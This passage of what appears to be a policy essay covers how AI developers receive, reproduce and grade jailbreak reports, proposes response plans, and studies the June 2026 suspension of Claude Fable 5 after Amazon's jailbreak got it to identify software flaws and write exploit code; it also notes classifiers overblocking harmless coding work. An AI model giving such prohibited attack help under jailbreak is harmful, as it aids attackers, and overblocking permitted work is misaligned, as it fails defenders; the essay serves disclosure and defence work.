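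People still disagree about how much damage capable open models will do in the meantime. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public sign of a new level of harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the claim, but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

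The October wave can't settle the question, because defenders and attackers also used closed models, and disclosures rose partly because defenders were finding more flaws. Lambert's better argument is that an attack needs several things to go right. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to attract victims before Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released a fix and users installed it. If the fix arrives within days, many such attacks will fail. A hospital that takes three months to update its browsers would remain exposed, even if every closed-model company verified its users perfectly.

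## Receiving jailbreak reports and grading their severity

The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after release, but it first has to learn about each jailbreak, and the person who finds one often works elsewhere. Ideally, the developer receives a report, reproduces the attack, grades its severity, warns other affected companies, fixes the problem and agrees with the finder on what to publish.

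Software companies have worked roughly this way for decades, but AI companies started recently. Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, *Model safety bug bounty*, offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers.

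### Where a finder can send a report

If a graduate student finds one prompt that gets dangerous answers about both biology and hacking from several companies' chatbots, the options for reporting it depend on the company and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed these options in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. The table combines their account with Anthropic's published rules.

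| Company and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty, by application | Up to $35,000; confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, biology, outside the bounty | Public web form (early 2026) | No stated deadline for a reply |
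| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty, by application | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks | Its vulnerability programme excludes them |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, since it set up its cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Safety is also a reason to be stricter in biology, because a report may contain weapon instructions that remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model. That justifies keeping the instructions secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

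The two writers also say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, also give an email address for jailbreaks. Under that bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith. But the rules exclude jailbreaks from the bounty, so the student can't be sure that either promise covers an emailed jailbreak, and probing a model for harmful answers usually violates the developer's terms of use.

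Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Making a model robust in general may take years, but Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique that Amazon had reported in Fable 5. If repairs are slow, Google has even more reason to want reports early. Its feedback button sends the company a harmful answer without the method that produced it, so engineers may not be able to find the cause.

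In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email isn't enough to establish how the company treats reports in general, but the email went to the address its bounty rules had given for reporting model problems.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. The two also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. This shows that liability worries developers, but it doesn't show that any of them ignored a report because of it. Silence may not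 protect a company, since the finder keeps a copy of the report and an automatic reply helps prove that it arrived.

### What a bounty participant may say

If the student is accepted into Anthropic's biology bounty, a confidentiality agreement will apply. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, and the published terms give no end date for this restriction. OpenAI's agreement likewise covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

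Anthropic follows a different rule when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Coordinated disclosure traditionally has an embargo of only a few months, during which the finder can still tell other affected companies. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

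There is a good case for some secrecy, because a jailbreak published before the fix could help criminals. Anthropic also offers participants benefits in return, including money and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers. But a permanent ban on disclosure can drive skilled people away, and some jailbreakers publish on X instead, where nobody controls the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

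### Reproducing the attack

Before grading a report, the developer has to confirm that the jailbreak works. A software bug usually produces the same result each time someone repeats the same steps, but a language model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. If a jailbreak works on 30 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that an engineer sees no success in three tries is:

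0.7³ ≈ 34%

With nine tries, the chance falls to 4 per cent. A developer that dismisses a report after two or three failed attempts will often be wrong, so a useful report gives the success rate and the number of attempts, along with the method, model version and settings.

Engineers also have to check whether the answers are any good. The student can't safely test instructions for growing a pathogen, and the engineer who opens the report may know no more biology than the student. CNAS recommends trying variants of the attack and running it against models across the industry. The cross-industry tests show which other companies to warn. They also help with grading, because a jailbreak is less serious if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

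### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers generally grade reports themselves, often against criteria that outsiders can't read. Anthropic, for example, sets payments in its biology bounty by an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them, but dispute the severity of even its findings.

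A bounty programme can publish its standard for accepting submissions in advance. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores some answers automatically by looking for predefined indicators of harmful content, and accepts a submission that scores 70 per cent or more. Detecting these indicators doesn't prove that the content is accurate or new to an attacker.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four axes.

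| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools give the same help | The output matches expert work, or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
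| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

With G for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability, the rules are:

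If G = 0, the level is 0.

If G > 0, the sum G + B + W + D determines the provisional level.

The final level may be higher than the provisional one, but never lower.

The levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise a jailbreak's level if, for example, it has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, no quick fix exists, or it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak.

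The first rule makes sense because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have adds little danger, however easy it is to use. But the rule also makes the severity level very sensitive to the capability gain score. For a public technique that works on the first try and covers many kinds of attack, a grader who scores capability gain as 0 stops and records level 0, while a grader who scores it as 1 also counts the points on the other three axes and could reach a much higher level.

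Anthropic's draft bans lowering a level after scoring, which limits pressure to downgrade a finding. A company could still score capability gain too low. The draft also doesn't make clear whether graders can raise the level of a jailbreak that has stopped at zero.

Capability gain depends partly on whether the output helps experts as well as novices. This criterion could underrate the threat to the hospital in the earlier example, because the criminal group can't write attack code and would benefit greatly from fairly ordinary code that would add little for an expert. A grader could report separate results for experts and novices.

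### How Log4Shell's score falls to zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in December 2021 in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. The US standards agency NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that can find this flaw. It assumes that no other tool or model could have done so in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability then. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

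The software flaw Log4Shell keeps its severity score of 10 because CVSS base metrics describe features of a flaw that stay constant over time, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, which maintains the system. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. *EPSS vs Log4Shell* reports that this estimate for Log4Shell rose from 35.5 per cent on 11 December 2021 to 94.4 per cent on 17 December.

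These numbers can all be reasonable because they measure different things. CVSS measures how severe the flaw is, EPSS how likely attackers are to exploit it, and CJS how much a jailbroken model adds by finding it. A company running unpatched Log4j is in danger regardless of the CJS level.

A current model was probably trained on many articles about Log4Shell, so finding that flaw is little evidence of whether it could find an unknown one. If a researcher demonstrates a jailbreak on an old flaw for safety and the grader scores only that demonstration, the jailbreak gets a zero, even if the same technique would reveal new flaws. Before accepting a zero, the grader should try the technique on tasks that existing tools can't do.

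### The Amazon finding under two baselines

The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shows how much a severity grade can depend on the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge the grader assumes attackers already have. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic compared the reported output with what other AI models could do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. With those models in the baseline, the capability gain is 0, so the finding rates CJS-0.

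A stricter grader might count only conventional tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. Capability gain would then probably be above zero, because a person needs some skill to examine code and write a demonstration. Breadth would also be above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization would be low if Moussouris is right that the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability would be low while Amazon kept the method confidential. The total would probably still be modest, but the finding would no longer be informational, and nobody could later lower its level.

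As with capability limits, the baseline that includes AI models is better for deciding what Fable 5 adds today, and the conventional baseline is better for tracking how much AI as a whole helps attackers. The AI baseline can shrink if the developer of a closed model later blocks the same help, but open-weight models stay in it permanently.

In the public argument in June, the two sides did not settle on either baseline. CNAS records that Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration said that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was describing the jailbreak's breadth and the administration was describing who reported it, so both statements could be true whether the jailbreak was trivial or dangerous.

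Neither baseline shows what the technique could do on harder tasks. A bypass of Fable 5 could in principle give users access to Mythos 5's abilities, which weaker models lack, though Anthropic says this one did not. Anthropic's published comparison covers the flaws in Amazon's report. Outsiders would learn more from a test on flaws that the weaker models can't find.

Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests while it was trying to get its product back on the market. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, and others can repeat the comparison because it named the models. But a company in that position should not be the only one to choose the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described this "baselining challenge" as an open question that common industry practices might help resolve.

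A developer can reduce the problem by stating the attacker's assumed skill and publishing a dated list of comparison tools before any report arrives. An outside expert could approve changes to the list. For a disputed case, the developer could publish a severity level for each baseline, so readers can tell whether the disagreement is about the jailbreak or the comparison.

### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum scales

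CNAS proposed four axes in June 2026, three of which resemble Anthropic's. "Universality" is close to breadth, "unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting help is and whether it was already available, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

The fourth axis, "depth", which the CJS scale doesn't measure separately, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that keep working through a long conversation or agentic task. This matters a great deal in cybersecurity, where one answer might explain a step but an agent might complete the whole attack. CNAS's axes also apply to other domains, while the CJS scale covers only cybersecurity.

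CNAS doesn't give points or a formula for combining the four axes, so two graders could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity. It does propose that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) do the grading instead of the company, through a standing process in which they would receive reports, reproduce attacks, assess their severity and authorise publication. This would remove the company's incentive to play down a finding, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret.

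In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include Meta and OpenAI as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so its system could spread a common approach beyond the companies that helped draft the CJS scale.

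But these are also the companies whose models the scale would grade. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that this creates a credibility problem and that a broader body would be preferable, such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that OWASP project. The concern is still reasonable, as is the warning that customers would have to translate between scales if each company had its own.

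### What software scores got wrong

CVSS gave the software industry a common way to rate the severity of flaws, but many organisations then used its base score alone to decide what to repair. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Organisations that prioritised flaws by their EPSS scores could cover the same risk with one-eighth of the work. FIRST never meant the base score to be used alone. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding information about current threats and each organisation's own systems.

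A jailbreak score has the same gap, because the CJS scale grades the technique and not each customer's deployment of the model. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a bank's live systems than in a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries. Customers would have to add that context themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

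Scores also depend on what graders know. *EPSS vs Log4Shell* points out that attackers were exploiting Log4Shell before its official listing, but EPSS did not capture this because it scores only listed flaws. Similarly, a jailbreak that criminals trade privately could get a discoverability score of 0 because the grader believes only one trusted researcher has it. Developers of closed models can partly check this by searching stored conversations for signs of the technique, and they should raise the score if they find other people using it.

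### Warning other developers

The student's prompt worked on several companies' products, so fixing one product leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued early on for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and remedies. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Information-Sharing* page lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses the agreement covers.

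That channel reaches only the Forum's members. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's June 2026 testimony to Congress, lists six, and they do not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a warning about one model reaches the people responsible for another.

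The finder could warn everyone directly, and Anthropic asks researchers in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to send separate reports to each affected organisation. But participants in the biology bounty are not allowed to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, so a participant who follows the policy could breach the bounty agreement. Anthropic could resolve this by adding one sentence to the agreement.

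A coordinator can do this work instead. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done it for software flaws since 1988, and its involvement means that no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely. In 2025 it published a note on jailbreaks that worked across many chatbots, which shows that it can handle jailbreak reports too.

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released it in July 2026. The student could use it to file one report instead of five. However, the tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose not to respond.

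### Fixing and publishing

The comparison with software is weakest after the developer confirms a jailbreak. When a software company publishes a flaw and a patch, its customers can install the patch, and the publicity encourages them to. Users of a closed model have nothing to install, because only the developer can change the safeguards, so publishing the exact prompt does little to protect them. It may also help attackers, who can reword the prompt or try it on open-weight models that nobody can update.

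Fixing a software bug rarely stops customers from using a program normally, but adding a classifier to stop a jailbreak can block harmless work. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon finding flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the finding really rated CJS-0, customers put up with those extra flags for very little added security.

These differences justify keeping working prompts secret for longer than the details of most software flaws, but they don't justify keeping everything secret. A notice could give the type of jailbreak, the models it affected, its severity and baseline, the dates of the report and the fix, and the success rate before and after the fix, without helping anyone repeat the attack. Customers could use such notices to compare companies, and other developers would know what to test.

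Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle these steps. It would verify who submitted each report, grade the report against a shared rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs. The finder could then publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the participating companies. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on severity and repair times.

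The clearinghouse would go further than CERT/CC by grading jailbreaks with a rubric made for AI and by paying finders. Because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, it would be an attractive target for thieves and would need strong security and rules for deleting material. If companies funded it, a developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to stop paying. Fixed contributions for several years would reduce that pressure.

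Developers could adopt much of this without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish their grading criteria, accept reports year-round on different kinds of harm, and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign the decision and include it in published statistics. The student might still disagree with the grade, but there would be a public record if a company routinely marked serious jailbreaks as minor.

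## Responding to a serious jailbreak, with the Claude Fable 5 suspension as the case

A severity grade is useful only if somebody acts on it. A developer's response to a jailbreak can range from watching for misuse to withdrawing the model, and the burden falls mostly on honest users. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, while the government and Anthropic were still arguing about whether the jailbreak mattered.

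### Six possible responses

CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the assessed risk. Its options range from patching the jailbreak, through broader corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It also suggests strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target. The table adds a milder option, monitoring, along with proposals for what evidence would justify each response and who should be able to order it.

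| Response, from cheapest to costliest | Evidence that would justify it | Who must be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for use of the technique | The output adds nothing to existing tools, or engineers can't reproduce the attack after many tries | The safeguards engineer on duty |
| Patch the known technique | Engineers can reproduce the attack, and it gives some prohibited help | The head of safeguards |
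| Widen the safety margin | Reworded versions get past the patch, or no patch is ready | The head of safeguards, with a date for review |
| Restrict by user | The help is dangerous, and the text of a request doesn't separate attackers from defenders | A senior executive |
| Withdraw the feature or the model | The attack gives severe help that attackers can't get elsewhere, and narrower measures would fail or take too long | An executive on call at any hour, or a government acting under a clear law |
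| Help defenders prepare | Attackers already have the technique, or can get the same help from a model nobody can recall | The developer for warnings; public authorities for the systems they oversee |

Watching a reported jailbreak without changing the service still requires some investigation. In a case separate from Amazon's, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic checked the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general public information. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. Findings like these justify leaving a service unchanged.

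A wider safety margin gives a developer time to refine its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false positives. This was a precaution, as Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Any such measure needs a review date, because the people it inconveniences are much less visible than a single successful attack.

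Restricting by user works only if the developer can already tell its users apart, since it can't build an identity check during an emergency. Helping defenders comes last in the table because thousands of organisations may have to change their systems, but it can start alongside any of the others.

The hardest decision is whether to withdraw a model before anyone knows how serious the jailbreak is. A rough test is to withdraw it during the investigation if:

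q × H > C

Here q is the chance that the jailbreak is as serious as feared, H is the harm per day that withdrawal would then prevent, and C is the daily cost of withdrawal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day without the model costs its users $50 million and that a jailbreak that serious would cause $1 billion of preventable harm a day. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if q is above 5 per cent. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about H. If attackers can get the same help from another model, withdrawal prevents almost no harm, so H is close to zero however alarming the output looks.

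### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found the disputed jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about an unrelated subject. They suggested he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

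Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order required the company to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government applied a "deemed export" standard, which treats giving a foreign national access inside the country as exporting the model.

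Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A script Willison was running, which sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, got its last answer at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59.

The order therefore withdrew the models in practice, although on paper it only restricted who could use them. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

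Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. The first talks ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. According to the same official, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and further fixes followed.

Anthropic eventually retrained a classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says Fable 5 may still answer in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

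### The four accounts

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026) reports the government's version, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave on X the weekend after the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. An official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the article gives no results.

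Another official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because the administration did not consider other models a national security threat, since none reached the level of Mythos. This argument has some merit, because a bypass that gives access to a small part of a very capable model's abilities might be improved to give access to more. But that is a reason to test the technique on harder tasks, and it is unclear from published accounts whether the government did so before issuing the order.

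Anthropic argued that weaker models could produce the same results. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people on that basis, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new launches. It supported, however, giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

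Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those talks. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies. If so, Amazon's warning was broader than the order that followed. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, and accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

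Katie Moussouris, the outside reviewer of Amazon's paper, runs the security company Luta Security and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* includes her objection to calling ordinary defensive work a bypass and describes the order as hasty and misguided. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

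Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper. Their experience still supports the letter's broader claim that other models can already find flaws and write working attack code. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the specialists also pointed out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities.

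### What remains disputed

Many of the conflicting claims come from unnamed people on both sides. The table draws on the articles already named and on Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

| Question | Officials and people close to the administration | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the launch? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government gave explicit approval; in another account, it had notice and did not object |
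| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours on Friday asking it to act | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes, without details of the threat |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Had a Chinese-linked group used the jailbreak? | Unnamed sources said the government suspected so | The White House never raised Chinese access with the company |
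| Were the safeguards good enough? | CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong |

Some of these accounts are compatible. CAISI could have found the safeguards strong overall and still wanted a better fix for one technique. Amodei could have offered to keep discussing the problem while refusing to take the model down that afternoon, which officials might reasonably call a refusal. "Explicit approval" is a much stronger claim than "did not object", and a dated record of what the government had agreed to would settle which is accurate.

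The suspected Chinese use would matter most, if true, because an adversary would already have the technique. Semafor, which first reported the suspicion, could not establish how the government had formed it or what evidence it had, so the reporting is too weak to support a conclusion either way.

It is also unclear how much the decision depended on the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a foreign telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access promptly when asked. The administration threatened export controls over that case a couple of weeks before the Fable 5 order, and the NSA was reportedly pushing for such controls before Fable 5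 came out.

The order's scope suggests that this earlier dispute mattered. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had its cyber abilities and had little need for the jailbreak, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to suspend Mythos 5 too. Concern about who had access to Mythos better explains its suspension. Anthropic was also in a separate court fight with the Pentagon over a contract, which the White House called completely unrelated.

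### The price of the settlement

Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so outsiders can't compare this drawback with the benefit. Moussouris had said that any fix would hurt defenders, and after the model returned she repeated the criticism in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She points out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

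She was right about the direction of the effect, though Anthropic did block the specific technique. She also predicts that other US developers will make their filters too sensitive to avoid export orders of their own. A government that punishes a visible jailbreak but ignores thousands of defenders blocked by filters does give companies a reason to overblock.

The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 also had drawbacks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model, and politicians in several European countries argued for AI systems that a foreign government could not switch off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let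 Anthropic keep serving Americans under the June order. But nationality is a poor test of intent, and the controls would have cut off a foreign engineer on Anthropic's own safeguards team while leaving an American criminal with access.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to work alongside them.
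- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also join a government clearinghouse for software flaws created by a June executive order.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Early testing of the safeguards is probably the most useful of these promises, because the government could find a problem before millions of people depended on the product. The promise to notify officials "quickly" would be easier to enforce if it specified a number of hours. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. Its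 example is a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, but a developer should act well before that point.

### Decisions that had no agreed rule

Nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI updated its safeguards, and the model was still publicly available in June, when Anthropic used it to reproduce Amazon's findings. Fable 5, by contrast, was suspended over a narrower jailbreak. The difference in the models' abilities might justify treating them differently, but the administration explained its capability threshold only after giving the order, through an unnamed official.

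There was also no agreed standard of evidence. A company can't respond properly to a threat unless the government describes it, and the government needs more evidence than the company's own tests. The central disagreement was whether other models gave the same help. The standing process that CNAS later proposed, with testing by CAISI and the NSA, would have addressed that question before the shutdown rather than after it.

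Authority was also unclear. Bessent heard the warning first, Lutnick issued the order at Trump's direction, CAISI and the NSA assessed the repairs, and the heads of several agencies approved the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for AI systems people use over the internet. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some export restrictions on AI models might be justified, but wanted Congress to write a predictable process into law.

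The two sides also had no agreed list of intermediate steps. Anthropic already routed flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, and could in principle have routed all security and code-repair requests there while engineers worked on the classifier, leaving the rest of the service running. This would have angered programmers, but far fewer people would have lost the model completely. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone proposed this.

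Anthropic did not know at the start what it had to do to get Claude Fable 5 back. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. The eventual settlement was much narrower and relied largely on a classifier that stops one known technique nearly every time. Two days after the model returned, people familiar with the matter told Axios that a clear approval process for future models still needed a lot of work. At the time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with the government.

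### A short response plan

A developer can settle most of these questions itself before launch. The numbers below are examples, and each developer would need to set its own.

1. The head of safeguards owns every serious report, and a named deputy covers nights and weekends. Either can restrict a feature or withdraw the model without asking the sales or product teams.
2. Within four hours of a credible report, the owner assigns engineers to reproduce the attack and search stored conversations for signs of its use. The owner also tells a named government contact what the company knows so far.
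3. Within 24 hours, the engineers test the technique on tasks that the tools in a dated comparison list can't do. If it succeeds, or if they still can't tell, the owner sends that whole category of requests to a weaker model that has failed the same tasks.
4. The owner withdraws the model if that restriction doesn't hold, or if attackers are already getting severe help and a narrower measure can't stop them in time. Where attackers already have the technique, the company also warns the organisations they are likely to target.
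5. Full service returns when an outside team has tried 300 substantially different new versions of the attack without success. If those versions are a fair sample, this limits the success rate to about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The repair must also wrongly block no more than an additional 0.5 per cent of ordinary requests in the affected category. If it blocks more, the owner can restore service only with a written reason and a date, no more than 30 days away, for reducing the errors.

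## Assigning responsibility inside the company and outside it

When the head of safeguards withdraws a model after a jailbreak, that decision depends on the earlier work of other people, who wrote the limit that the jailbreak broke, tested the model against it and approved the release. If the same people did all three, nobody was well placed to notice a mistake.

### Six jobs and who should hold them

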